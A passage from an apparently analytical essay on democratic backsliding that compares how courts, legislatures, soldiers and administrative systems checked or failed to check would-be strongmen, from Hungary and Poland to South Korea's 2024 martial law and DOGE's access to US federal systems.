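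The two countries also started at different levels on the index, and attacks on the courts lower it directly. Above all, nobody can observe how fast PiS would have moved with a two-thirds majority, or with an opponent as president. The presidency was a veto point throughout, but for most of those years Duda wanted roughly what the government wanted.

### Why some ruling parties resist their leaders

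Kukec and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on *party cohesion*, meaning how far a party's members in different offices act together. They compare three pairs of countries with similar forms of government: Hungary and the United Kingdom, Poland and Romania, and the United States and Brazil. In their judgement, the leaders of Hungary, Poland and the United States had cohesive parties behind them, and the leaders of the other three countries did not.

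Like Orbán, Boris Johnson led a single-party government in a parliamentary system. In 2019 he suspended the British Parliament for five weeks during the dispute over leaving the European Union, and the Supreme Court overturned the suspension. He then won a large majority, but his Conservative Party remained divided. After he misled Parliament about gatherings that broke COVID-19 rules, a rebellion by his own ministers forced him to resign as prime minister. A parliamentary committee with a Conservative majority later found that he had lied to Parliament.

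Romania's Social Democrats tried to weaken the courts and anti-corruption prosecutors between 2017 and 2019. President Klaus Iohannis, who came from an opposing party, had to sign many of the bills, but he slowed them by first sending them to the Constitutional Court. The effort ended when the governing coalition collapsed over whether the junior party's leader should be its joint candidate for president, a dispute unrelated to the courts. Madison had hoped that politicians' competing ambitions would restrain one another, which is what happened in Romania, though more or less by accident.

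Jair Bolsonaro had no comparable party in Brazil. He ran for president with a minor party that won about 10 percent of the seats in the lower house and 5 percent in the Senate, and he refused to bargain for a majority coalition. Congress obstructed his bills and decrees. His justice minister resigned and accused him of interfering in police investigations, and his defence minister rebuked him for threatening to deploy the military.

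The United States has strong formal checks, but its parties have become more national and more disciplined. Republican senators prevented Donald Trump's conviction in both impeachment trials. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, the party censured members who had opposed him, and some faced primary challengers. Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, said in 2025, "We are all afraid." Trump kept control of the party through four years out of office, so his control did not depend on the powers of the presidency.

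The argument is plausible, but these six cases cannot test it, because Kukec and colleagues chose countries where party cohesion and successful attacks on the courts went together. They also look for cohesion "around" those attacks, which makes the explanation partly circular, since a party whose members resist an attack is less cohesive by definition. A better test would measure party discipline on unrelated matters before any attack began. The leaders' parties also differed in how many seats they held. Bolsonaro would have struggled even if his party had been perfectly obedient, because it held only a tenth of the lower house. The British case is the most informative of the six, because Johnson had a majority and still lost his party's support.

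*The Origins of Elected Strongmen* (2024), by Erica Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joseph Wright, argues that democracy is in more danger when the ruling party is *personalist*, meaning that it exists mainly to advance its leader's career. Its politicians owe their positions to the leader and have poor prospects without him, so they have little reason or ability to resist him. Personal politics was not enough for Bolsonaro, because he had almost no party to command. A leader does not have to found the party, however. *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, by Riedl, McCoy and colleagues, describes Trump as having captured a strong existing party and Orbán as having transformed one.

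### What leaders do without a majority

Riedl and colleagues use 15 case studies to explain why leaders choose different routes. *Legislative capture*, the most common, needs a disciplined party that controls the legislature, as in Hungary and Poland. A popular president without such a party can use *plebiscitary override*, asking voters to approve changes the legislature would refuse. A president who has neither may attempt an *executive power grab* by ignoring or closing other institutions, as Kais Saied did when he shut Tunisia's parliament in 2021. In a fourth route, *elite collusion*, several parties or powerful groups share power at the public's expense, and no single leader has to take control.

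Leaders often combine these routes. When Hugo Chávez won Venezuela's presidency in 1998, his party and its allies held only about a third of the seats in the legislature. He won a referendum on electing an assembly to write a new constitution. The assembly took over the legislature's lawmaking, and new elections gave him a majority. He could then use legislative capture as well. When the opposition boycotted the 2005 elections, he gained complete control of the legislature and, through it, of the courts.

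The Supreme Courts of Venezuela and Ecuador could have intervened early, because neither country's existing constitution provided for a constituent assembly, but both courts let the plan go ahead. A refusal then might have mattered far more than one several years later, when each president's supporters controlled judicial appointments.

Chávez's own allies thwarted him once. In 2007 he proposed to abolish the limit on presidential re-election but keep the limits on mayors and governors. His local politicians therefore had little reason to get out the vote, and he lost the referendum. Two years later he proposed to abolish their limits too, and won. They had no legal veto over the referendum, but he needed them to turn out voters, and he got their help by letting them benefit from the change.

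El Salvador offers a recent example of a leader escaping a term limit through legislative capture. CIVICUS's *Autocracy by legal means* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. In 2021, President Nayib Bukele's party used its supermajority to replace the attorney general and the judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber.
2. The new judges reinterpreted the constitution's ban on consecutive presidential terms.
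3. Bukele took six months' leave to satisfy their interpretation and won a second term in 2024.
4. His party changed the procedure for amending the constitution.
5. In July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits and lengthened terms to six years.

The ban stayed in the constitution while its meaning changed, so a list of El Salvador's formal rules would have shown a working term limit in 2024. Such evasion is common. Freedom House's *Overstaying Their Welcome* (2026) reports that in at least 36 countries, the current head of state has changed the rules to stay in power or benefited from such a change. More than 85 percent of the presidents trying to stay longer govern countries that Freedom House rates "Not Free". This may mean that strong democratic institutions deter such attempts, but the rating partly reflects the same abuses of power.

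### When is resistance worth the cost?

Formal models help separate the reasons a judge or legislator might not resist. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) fits several of these models into one framework. In its terms, courts, legislatures and other elite checks are *horizontal* restraints, while voters provide *vertical* restraint. A leader tries to gain authority, and a restrainer, such as a judge, decides whether to oppose the attempt. Opposing it lowers the judge's payoff by *c* and succeeds with probability *q*.

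In a simple version, policy starts at 0, and a leader who succeeds will move it to *x*. The judge's ideal policy is *β*, and the harm she suffers from a policy is its squared distance from that ideal. If the leader is certain to stay in office, she gains from opposing him only when

*q* × *x*(*x* − 2*β*) > *c*

The expression *x*(*x* − 2*β*) is the extra harm that the new policy would do her. Suppose *x* is 10, *β* is 2 and *q* is 0.4. Opposing is then worth 0.4 × 10 × 6 = 24 to her, so she will do it if it costs her less than 24. The leader can prevent this in several ways:

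| What the leader changes | Highest cost at which opposing is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 |
| Replaces her with a judge whose ideal is 4 | 8 |
| Replaces her with a judge whose ideal is 5 or more | none: the judge never opposes |
| Halves her chance of success to 0.2 | 12 |

He can also leave the judge and her powers alone and raise the expected penalty for opposing him above 24, for example by threatening her career. In the real cases, Fidesz's appointments changed the judges' preferences, Poland's two-thirds rule reduced judges' chance of success, and fear of retaliation raised the expected penalty for American legislators. Only a change in preferences produces absorption. A judge who faces threats or has lost her powers may still disagree with the leader, and she might resist again if conditions changed.

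Other models in the review explain why politicians who dislike a leader's methods may let him continue. In a 2023 model by Hollyer and colleagues, a party tolerates a charismatic leader who manipulates elections because removing him would help the opposition win. Helmke and colleagues (2022) find that two parties can restrain each other from rigging elections if each could retaliate once in office. That restraint fails if one can rig elections much more effectively than the other.

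In a model by Howell and colleagues (2023), the restrainer disagrees with the leader in normal times but might want strong action in an emergency, so she grants him some extra authority. He then asks for more. If she refuses, he keeps what he already has and uses it to the full, so refusing no longer restores the original limits. Expanding his power in small steps therefore helps the leader when the future is uncertain, although it didn't in the simple veto-player model. The Hungarian parliament's grants of decree powers during the pandemic are the kind of decision the model describes, although Fidesz's control of parliament is a simpler explanation.

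Researchers have done little to test these ideas. Of the 37 empirical papers that Grillo and colleagues classify, only ten study horizontal restraints. The rest study voters, who are much easier to recruit for experiments than judges and ministers.

### How often resistance works

Friesen and Riedl recorded 1,170 attacks on democracy under backsliding governments in 14 countries, including Hungary, Poland, Turkey, India and Brazil. The attacks ranged from laws that weakened the courts to the killing of journalists. About two-thirds were on the media, civil society, civil liberties or opposition parties. Attacks on courts, legislatures and other institutions were rarer but usually more severe, and the most severe attacks were the most likely to take a legal form.

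Governments carried out 70.6 percent of the attacks in full and 18.1 percent in part. Opponents fully blocked 11.2 percent, including cases in which the people responsible were later held to account.

Friesen and Riedl scored each attack from 0 (carried out in full) to 1 (blocked) and estimated how much each kind of resistance raised the score. Judicial resistance was the strongest predictor. Going from no judicial resistance to the maximum raised the score by 0.52, compared with 0.32 for the bureaucracy, 0.28 for the legislature, 0.17 for domestic civil society and 0.09 for citizen protests. Among the 114 most severe attacks, only resistance by judges and the bureaucracy made a statistically significant difference. "Bureaucracy" here includes soldiers who refuse anti-democratic orders, so the result covers practical vetoes as well as legal ones.

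Part of the judicial effect is built into the measure. A ruling that strikes down a law counts as strong resistance, and it is also the reason the law fails. The comparison across different levels of party control is more revealing:

| | Ruling party has a minority in the legislature | Majority | Supermajority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks recorded | 185 | 515 | 449 |
| Attacks that met any judicial resistance | 27% | 14% | 5% |
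| Attacks that met any bureaucratic resistance | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| Increase in blocking score from full judicial resistance | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Increase from full bureaucratic resistance | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Increase from full legislative resistance | 0.34 | 0.11 | none |

Under a supermajority, judges resist less than a fifth as often as under a minority government, but when they resist fully, they are still about half as effective. The rarity of resistance therefore seems to be a bigger problem than its weakness. The estimate of 0.35 is rough because it rests on only about 22 attacks (5 percent of 449). Judges facing a supermajority may also resist only when they expect to win, which would inflate the estimate.

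The pattern doesn't prove that legislative control makes judges give in. A leader popular enough to win a supermajority may intimidate judges through that popularity alone. Supermajorities can also turn their attacks into laws, and Friesen and Riedl find that courts resist lawful-looking attacks less often than open abuses of power. The figures also leave out any leaders the courts deterred.

### Why vetoes that fail together offer less protection

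In these figures, different checks tend to weaken together. When the ruling party has a supermajority, legislators, judges and officials all resist less often. A constitution with many veto points can therefore offer much less protection than their number suggests.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose any one of five players can stop an attempted seizure of power. If each blocks it with probability 0.4, independently of the others, the attempt gets past all five with probability 0.6^5, or about 8 percent.

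Now suppose that half the time one party controls all five players, and each blocks with probability 0.05. The rest of the time it doesn't control them, and each blocks with probability 0.75. Each player's average probability of blocking is still 0.4. But attempts succeed 77 percent of the time when the party controls the players (0.95^5) and 0.1 percent of the time when it doesn't (0.25^5). Overall, about 39 percent of attempts succeed, nearly five times as many as before. A leader who could wait until the party controlled all five players would succeed 77 percent of the time.

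Increasing the number of players from five to ten, all of the same kind, would only reduce the share of attempts that succeed from 39 to 30 percent. Adding a single player to the original five would reduce it to 23 percent if that player blocked with probability 0.4 whichever party was in control. Poland's opposition mayors were independent of PiS in this way, but they had no veto over its laws on the courts.

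## Do veto points stop coups and self-coups?

Orbán and PiS needed other people's consent, but a general who sends tanks to the presidential palace, or a president who closes parliament by force, mainly needs obedience. A legal veto can obstruct them only if it changes what soldiers, police and officials do.

Graham and colleagues found that constitutional limits on power protect democracies against military coups. This is puzzling, because people who plot coups have already decided to ignore the constitution. One possible explanation comes from research on how soldiers choose sides.

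### Coups as coordination games

For his book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coups worldwide between 1950 and 2000 and conducted hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. He argues that a coup is a *coordination game*, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing, rather than a battle won by the stronger force or an election won by the more popular side. An officer who backs the losing side may go to prison or be shot, so he backs the side he expects to win, even if he would have preferred the other.

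Plotters therefore try to persuade the rest of the army that almost everyone already supports them. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, a review of the book, explains that this is why they so often seize the main radio station. According to another review, in War on the Rocks, Singh advises plotters to announce that they have won instead of giving long speeches about the justice of their cause, because enough officers may believe the announcement to make it true. Coups led by senior generals also succeed more often, since generals have more connections and influence.

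An example shows how a parliament without troops could affect the result. Suppose a president orders ten colonels to enforce an illegal decree, and each will obey only if he expects at least six of the others to obey. All ten obey if they all expect obedience, and none do if they all expect refusal, even though their weapons and their opinion of the president are the same in both cases.

Now suppose parliament votes to cancel the decree. If a colonel hears about it in a private phone call, he learns that the order is unlawful, but he doesn't know whether the other nine have heard. If he watches the vote on live television, he knows that the others have probably seen it and that they expect him to have seen it too. The televised vote gives all ten a reason to expect the others to refuse. But it has to come before the president's side has persuaded them to expect obedience.

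*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo 2026) turns this reasoning into a statistical model. A coup succeeds if the share of potential participants who join is at least *θ*, which measures the strength of the regime. Someone who joins gains *b* if the coup succeeds and loses *k* if it fails, while someone who stays out gets nothing either way. Joining is therefore worthwhile only to someone who thinks the chance of success is greater than *k*/(*b* + *k*). Each person has their own slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ*.

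When those estimates are very accurate, the coup in the model succeeds only if *θ* is no greater than *b*/(*b* + *k*). If *b* is 1 and *k* is 3, plotters can overthrow only a regime that a quarter or fewer of the officers could bring down. If *k* rises to 9, the limit falls to a tenth. With the same defences, a regime that 20 percent of the officers could topple would fall in the first case and survive in the second.

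The same reasoning applies to a self-coup if *b* and *k* are the rewards and penalties for helping the president. A court ruling might raise *k*, because an officer who obeys the president after the ruling can no longer claim he thought the order was lawful. Long-established constitutional limits might do the same in advance. This would explain Graham and colleagues' finding, though they did not test this explanation.

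Past events can also shape expectations. In the model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), officers who have seen a government survive a coup attempt conclude that it is strong. They may then hold back from another attempt, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to hold back.

There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on the theory. Baker and colleagues cite laboratory experiments that gave only limited support to such models' predictions, apparently because people reason fewer steps ahead than the models assume. The theory is also hard to test against the idea that coups are battles, because officers will often expect the side with more guns to win.

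### How often coups and self-coups succeed

Powell and Thyne, who maintain one of the standard lists of coups, define a coup much as Bermeo does, and count it as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois also includes self-coups. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies between 1945 and early 2026. Excluding the conspiracies, about 54 percent of attempts succeeded.

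Self-coups are rarer, and researchers disagree about how many have occurred. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, combined eight international datasets with original research and found 147 in democracies and dictatorships between 1950 and 2022. John Chin and Joe Wright, writing in Asia Times in December 2024, counted 46 by democratically elected leaders since 1945. Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze (2022), in *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt*, found 31 under any type of government, nine of them in democracies.

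| Count | What it covers | Attempts | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline Center | Coups of all kinds, 1945 to early 2026 | 880 | 54% |
| Chin and Wright | Self-coups by elected leaders, 1945 to 2024 | 46 | over 80% |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Self-coups in dictatorships, 1951 to 2021 | 21 | 86% |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues | Self-coups in democracies, 1951 to 2021 | 9 | 44% |

The two success rates for democracies are far apart, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If 80 percent of self-coups really succeeded, a random set of nine would include four or fewer successes only about 2 percent of the time. The difference in definitions probably matters more. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count only attempts to coerce or shut down another branch of government. Chin and Wright also count illegal interference in elections and attacks on opposition leaders, which a president can probably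 get away with more easily than closing a parliament. The narrower count is more relevant to whether veto players can defend themselves, but it includes only nine cases.

If the higher figure is roughly right, sitting leaders succeed much more often than people who try to overthrow them. The coordination theory plausibly explains why. A president's orders arrive through the normal chain of command and look lawful, so each officer initially expects the others to obey. A rebel general has to create that expectation himself.

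Success rates for coups and self-coups cover only the attempts that plotters and leaders chose to make, presumably because they expected to win. Baker and colleagues note that coup attempts have become less frequent, while the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable. Governments may have become harder to overthrow, so plotters give up their weaker plans, or coups may have become less rewarding. The success rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

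Self-coups by elected leaders have become more common. According to Chin and Wright, a third of them took place in the decade before their article. Bermeo's count for the years after 2000 was much lower, partly because she included only leaders who suspended the constitution outright, as about one in five of the leaders on Chin and Wright's list did.

A failed self-coup usually ends a leader's career. Chin and Wright found only one leader who stayed in office for more than a year after failing, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, and he had to agree to early elections in which he would not stand. So a president who attempts a self-coup is probably either desperate or confident of success.

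### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol seems to have been both politically vulnerable and well connected in the security services. His party had lost the April 2024 parliamentary election by a wide margin, and his wife faced several investigations. He had also given army, police and intelligence posts to alumni of his high school. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, reports that he and his allies had discussed martial law since about March.

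The main events ran as follows:

- **10:27 pm, December 3.** Yoon declared martial law on television, the first such declaration in 45 years. The decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and put the media under military control, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*.
- **Just after 1:00 am, December 4.** All 190 members who had reached the Assembly voted to demand an end to martial law.
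- **About 4:30 am.** Yoon said that he would withdraw the order.
- **December 14.** The Assembly impeached him.
- **January 15, 2025.** Investigators arrested him, at the second attempt.
- **April 4.** The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office.

South Korea's constitution obliges the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. The Assembly has 300 members, so the motion needed 151 votes. It received 190, and would have failed if 40 fewer members had got into the building. Eighteen of the 190 belonged to Yoon's party, so his opponents could have passed the motion alone. In Tsebelis's terms, the Assembly was a veto player that the president had not absorbed.

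The members were able to vote because other people had slowed the soldiers down. GIGA reports that the troops arrived late and that some stalled or refused orders. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, broadcast his journey to parliament and called on citizens to defend it. Those who came blocked soldiers from the main hall. Yoon's decree had given the army control of the media, but the army had no time to use it. As a result, the opposition sent the kind of public signal that plotters in Singh's account try to send from a radio station.

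Soldiers took over the offices of the National Election Commission, and GIGA concludes that significant parts of the deployed units carried out unlawful orders. It thinks a less amateurish attempt might have worked. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* likewise judges that democracy barely survived. The Assembly would have had the same legal power however the night went, but its ability to use that power depended on a delay of perhaps an hour.

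In the slower stages, veto points also worked in Yoon's favour. The Presidential Security Service, which guards the president, had hundreds of agents at his residence and blocked the first attempt to arrest him, despite a court warrant. Three of the Constitutional Court's nine seats were empty, and removing a president takes six votes, so at first any one of the six sitting judges could have blocked his removal. The acting president, Han Deok-soo, refused to fill the seats. The Assembly impeached Han too, and his replacement filled two of the three seats.

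In this case speed helped the defenders more than it helped President Yoon. The public overwhelmingly opposed martial law at the start, but conservative groups increasingly rallied to Yoon during the weeks of delay. In January his supporters stormed a courthouse and searched for the judge who had approved his detention.

### Peru, Guatemala, Tunisia and Brazil

President Alberto Fujimori's party held few seats in Peru's Congress when he demanded special powers to fight terrorism in 1992. Congress resisted, and on April 5 he announced that he was dissolving it. The army surrounded the building with tanks and kept the members out. About two weeks later, legislators met elsewhere and swore in one of his vice presidents to replace him, but the army ignored them. Most Peruvians polled approved of what Fujimori had done.

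Jorge Serrano of Guatemala attempted a self-coup on May 25, 1993, when he faced a corruption investigation that he feared would lead to impeachment. The Constitutional Court declared his decree void that day, but the army went along with him at first. Over the next week, the electoral tribunal refused to organize the vote he wanted, and business groups, unions and newspapers joined the opposition. The army then withdrew its support, and Serrano left office on June 1. His attempt would come close to counting as a success under a rule like Powell and Thyne's, which requires seven days in power.

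In December 2022 Peru's president, Pedro Castillo, announced that he was dissolving Congress, as Fujimori had. The armed forces and police refused to support him, and Congress removed him within hours.

President Kais Saied of Tunisia suspended parliament and dismissed the prime minister on the night of July 25, 2021. Soldiers stopped the speaker from entering the parliament building. The 2014 constitution provided for a constitutional court that could have ruled on the president's emergency powers, but it had never been formed because the parties had not agreed on its members. Crowds celebrated Saied's move, and early polls showed strong support for it. Members of parliament met online in March 2022 and voted to cancel his emergency measures, and he dissolved parliament the same day.

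Brazil's case differs because the plotters never issued a public order. Jair Bolsonaro narrowly lost the October 2022 presidential election, and the electoral court announced the result that evening. The commanders of the army and air force later told police that Bolsonaro had shown them a draft decree to overturn the result, and that they had refused to take part. The navy's commander was apparently willing. On January 8, 2023, a week after the new president took office, Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Security forces cleared the buildings within hours, and polls found that a large majority of Brazilians condemned the attack.

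In late 2024, Brazil's federal police accused Bolsonaro and 36 former associates of a plot that included assassination, the Otago Daily Times reported in *'Self-coup' bids inspired by Trump*. The Supreme Court convicted him in September 2025 and sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison. The ruling came too late to block the attempt, but it may deter others.

| Attempt | First formal opposition | What the armed forces did | Public opinion | Outcome |
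|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1992 | Legislators swore in a rival president after about two weeks | Obeyed | Mostly supportive | Succeeded |
| Guatemala, 1993 | Constitutional Court ruled the same day | Obeyed at first, then withdrew support within a week | Organized groups turned against it | Failed |
| Tunisia, 2021 | Parliament voted after eight months | Obeyed | Mostly supportive at first | Succeeded |
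| Brazil, 2022 | Electoral court had already confirmed the result | Army and air force commanders refused | Opposed the January attack | Failed |
| South Korea, 2024 | Assembly voted within three hours | Divided; some units stalled | Strongly opposed at first | Failed |

In this table, quick legal responses are associated with failed self-coups, as the coordination theory predicts. But the comparison is less informative than it looks, because an obedient army can cause both a late vote and the leader's success. Peru's legislators were slow partly because tanks already surrounded their building, and soldiers also kept Tunisia's parliament from meeting.

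Public opinion fits the outcomes just as well. Fujimori and Saied attacked unpopular parliaments and had most of the public behind them. The armies of Peru and Tunisia might have hesitated if crowds had gathered against the president, and the soldiers in Seoul might have moved faster through a friendly crowd. We can't separate the effect of a vote from the effect of popularity with only five cases, and an officer might consider both when he guesses what his colleagues will do.

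### Rival armed forces

Some rulers set up other armed forces to watch the army, a practice called *counterbalancing*. These forces might be a presidential guard, a militarized police force or a militia. They sit outside the military chain of command and close to the places that plotters would need to seize. Counterbalancing applies Madison's plan of setting ambition against ambition to armed forces.

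*Coup-proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) describes how the governments of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria guarded against coups. They built parallel militaries and gave sensitive posts to people tied to them by loyalties such as family or sect. They also created several internal security agencies, encouraged professional expertise in the regular army, and funded all of this generously. Quinlivan argues that these policies together made the regimes coup-proof.

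*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, disputes that conclusion. It finds that sophisticated coup-proofing ended runs of coups and helped rulers stay in office longer, but the risk of a coup remained high even for long-serving rulers.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested counterbalancing with data from many countries and 16 case studies. Coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the army with other armed forces. De Bruin found that this was more because some soldiers had a reason to fight back than because plotters found it harder to organize across several forces. Members of a presidential guard, for example, have much to lose from a coup, because a new government might disband the guard or fear that the ousted ruler would use it to return.

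This complicates Singh's theory a little, because his officers mainly want to be on the winning side, while De Bruin's guardsmen may resist even when the plotters seem to be ahead. A few people who will resist regardless can change what everyone else expects. In the example of the ten colonels, each would obey only if he expected six others to obey. If four were certain to refuse, each of the other six could expect at most five others to obey, so the order would fail.

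Counterbalancing did not make coup attempts less frequent, and creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. In an interview published by Hamilton College, De Bruin attributed some of these attempts to resentment within the regular army. The effect appears to depend on the kind of force. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's later book, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of an attempt, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. The review adds that De Bruin cannot rule out that the risk was higher simply because rulers create new forces when they already have reason to fear a coup.

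Rival forces also make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. De Bruin compares a 1963 coup in the Dominican Republic that killed nobody with a 1965 coup there that grew into a civil war. A practical veto held by armed people can thus be much more dangerous to use than a legal one.

All of this evidence concerns coups against a ruler. Counterbalancing may well make a self-coup easier, because the extra forces usually answer to the president. In a mild example, South Korea's Presidential Security Service protected Yoon from arrest after both the Assembly and a court had acted against him. State police who answer to elected governors, as in Brazil, are a better safeguard against a president because he can't dismiss their commanders.

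### How much the defences depended on refusal

Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that military backing separates successful self-coups from failed ones. In the democracies they studied, the presidents who managed to close another branch of government had the army's support, and all but one of those who failed lacked it. Friesen and Riedl similarly find that officials and soldiers, as well as judges, helped to stop the gravest attacks on democracy.

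If officers back the side they expect to win, an army's refusal depends partly on earlier events, so legal vetoes may matter more than this claim implies when taken literally. In Ecuador in 2005, President Lucio Gutiérrez tried to remove the entire Supreme Court. Congress then voted to depose him, and he refused to go. The army withdrew its support and escorted him out of the palace. The soldiers' refusal was decisive, but by then they knew from the vote whom the law recognized as president.

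American commanders also gave legal reasons for refusing to help Donald Trump stay in office after the 2020 election. On January 12, 2021, six days after his supporters attacked the Capitol, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the armed forces that disrupting the constitutional process was against the law and that Joe Biden would become president. Courts had by then rejected Trump's fraud claims dozens of times. The commanders might have refused even without those rulings, since their chairman, Mark Milley, had been warning the White House for months to keep the army out of politics. But the rulings gave them a reason to refuse that did not depend on who they thought should govern.

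Practical vetoes were therefore nearly indispensable, and legal vetoes helped mainly when they came early enough to influence the people who could refuse orders. In Peru and Tunisia, legislators objected, but soldiers obeyed the president. In Brazil, two commanders' refusal stopped the decree before any court had to rule on it. Guatemala and South Korea needed both kinds of veto. Not every soldier refused in either country, but it was enough that some hesitated. A leader could remove that protection by replacing soldiers with AI.

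El Salvador is the exception among the failures that Pion-Berlin and colleagues studied. In February 2020 President Nayib Bukele entered the legislature with about 50 heavily armed soldiers and police and gave members a week to approve a loan for his security plan. The army supported him, but a few days later the Supreme Court ruled that he had violated the constitution, and he withdrew the threat. He had less reason to fight the judges than Fujimori did, because he was popular and an election was a year away. After that election, his party replaced the judges.

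## Can control of a few administrative systems get round the veto points?

Yoon Suk Yeol's martial law depended on soldiers, and some of them stalled. When a leader needs fewer people, fewer can refuse. One way to need fewer is to take control of *nodes*, meaning offices, computer systems or suppliers that give whoever controls them power over many others. A government may have hundreds of agencies and still pay most of its bills through one bureau. If whoever runs that bureau can cut off money to the other agencies, a constitution that divides power among many bodies may protect less than it seems to.

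### Luttwak's machine

*Coup d’État* (Luttwak 2016), a handbook that the strategist Edward Luttwak first published in 1968, makes the classic case that plotters can seize power by infiltrating a small but critical part of the state and using it to cut the government off from the rest. They need no army of their own, because the state supplies the force.

Control of a few administrative systems can get round the veto points because a large bureaucracy has to divide its tasks among departments, each with a chain of command and fixed procedures. Officials carry out an order if it comes from the right office at the right level. Luttwak compares such a state to a machine whose levers plotters try to seize, which only works if officials obey mechanically. Officials have a practical veto if they judge whether an order is proper before they act on it. Luttwak argues that they do this in the most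 advanced countries, so a coup there is very difficult.

Luttwak sets three conditions for a coup. First, only a small part of the population takes part in politics, so most people will not react. Second, the country is largely independent. In 1956 Hungary's revolutionaries took control of all the institutions of power in Budapest, but they did not control the Soviet army, which took its orders from Moscow. Third, power has a political centre that plotters can seize, or a few centres that they can identify. He thinks a coup in Beirut would gain control of only parts of the city and its suburbs, because each of Lebanon's religious communities has its own leaders and armed forces.

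He reckons that a coup in Washington in 1800 would have seized very little, since the federal government was hardly more than an agent of the states. By 1900, a coup there could have won considerable control over much of the country. The main veto players in the constitution were the same in both years, but far more of the country's business ran through Washington in 1900, and counting veto players would not show that change.

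Governments sometimes have good reasons to concentrate control in one organization. In 1977 South Korea merged the security units of its army, navy and air force, at American urging, to respond better to North Korean raids. Two years later Chun Doo-hwan, the general who led the merged command, used it to seize power after the president's assassination. Luttwak says this could not have happened with three competing organizations. His claim is too strong, but Chun would at least have had rivals with forces of their own.

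Control of key systems can also help people resist a seizure of power. When General Kornilov tried to move troops to Petrograd in 1917, Russian railway workers refused to run the trains, and his attempt collapsed. The people who run such systems may hold a much stronger practical veto than most officials.

The United States fails to meet at least two of Luttwak's conditions for a coup, because political participation is broad and the states are separate centres of power. But a president already lawfully commands the executive branch, and might use a few of its systems to get round Congress, the courts and the states.

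### What the Department of Government Efficiency reached

President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on January 20, 2025. It was a renamed White House technology unit, not a department created by Congress. Elon Musk led its work until late May. DOGE placed small teams in agencies and sought access to their computer systems. Its staff acted with the president's approval, so this was not a coup in Luttwak's sense, but the case still tests his idea about levers.

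The Treasury's payment system handles trillions of dollars a year, according to Roll Call's *Trump administration pans judge’s order limiting Treasury system access* (2025). Anyone who can read its records can see who receives federal money, and if they can also change or hold payments, they can stop spending that Congress has ordered. DOGE's access was officially read-only, though the Treasury later told a court that it had mistakenly given one staff member the ability to make changes for a brief period. The department's most senior career official had resisted DOGE's requests, but he was one person, unlike the Russian railway workers, and his superiors could replace him. They put him on leave, and he retired.

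The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, holds records on tens of millions of employees, retirees and job applicants. It gave administrator-level permissions to 20 people who had not had the required privacy training, according to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026). Such records can help a president find the officials he wants to replace. OPM also set up an email system that could reach almost the whole civilian workforce. On January 28 it used the system to offer employees several months' pay to resign. A judge paused the deadline on February 6 but let the offer go ahead six days later, by which time about 75,000 people had accepted.

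DOGE also gained access to Social Security records, which cover nearly everyone in the country. Reading them lets officials match people's identities across agencies, but it doesn't stop anyone's benefits.

Control over contracts worked differently, by adding a point at which the president's appointees could stop spending. On February 26 Trump told agencies to review their contracts and grants with their DOGE teams, and to build systems in which employees would justify each payment in writing. Poland's ruling party had added a similar point of control inside the Constitutional Tribunal.

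Several laws applied. The Privacy Act limits the sharing of personal records between agencies and requires agencies to keep them secure. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions. The Impoundment Control Act restricts a president's power to withhold money that Congress has approved. By August 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, had found three violations of that act (Carrier and Carothers, 2025, *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*), but its findings do not release the money.

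Shortly after taking office, Trump had also dismissed 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate abuses inside agencies. Outsiders can sue only over what they know about, so these dismissals may have weakened the courts too.

### How quickly the courts acted

Four disputes show how far the timing varied:

| Action | First court order against it | Appeals and later rulings | What courts could not fully undo |
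|---|---|---|---|
| DOGE access to Treasury payment systems, from late January 2025 | February 8, 2025 | Judge loosened the limits in May 2025; government appealed in July; appeal still open in March 2026 | Whatever staff had already learned |
| DOGE access to OPM records, from January 2025 | June 2025, in the New York case | Judge ruled the access unlawful on October 20, 2026; remedy undecided | Use of the records before the ruling, and any untraced copies |
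| DOGE access to Social Security records, from February 2025 | March 20, 2025 | Appeals court left the limits in place; Supreme Court lifted them on June 6, 2025, while the case continued | Use of the records, and any untraced copies |
| Freeze on foreign aid, from January 20, 2025 | February 13, 2025 | Supreme Court let an order to pay for finished work stand in March 2025, but let the government withhold $4 billion in September | Closed programmes, lost staff and expired funds |

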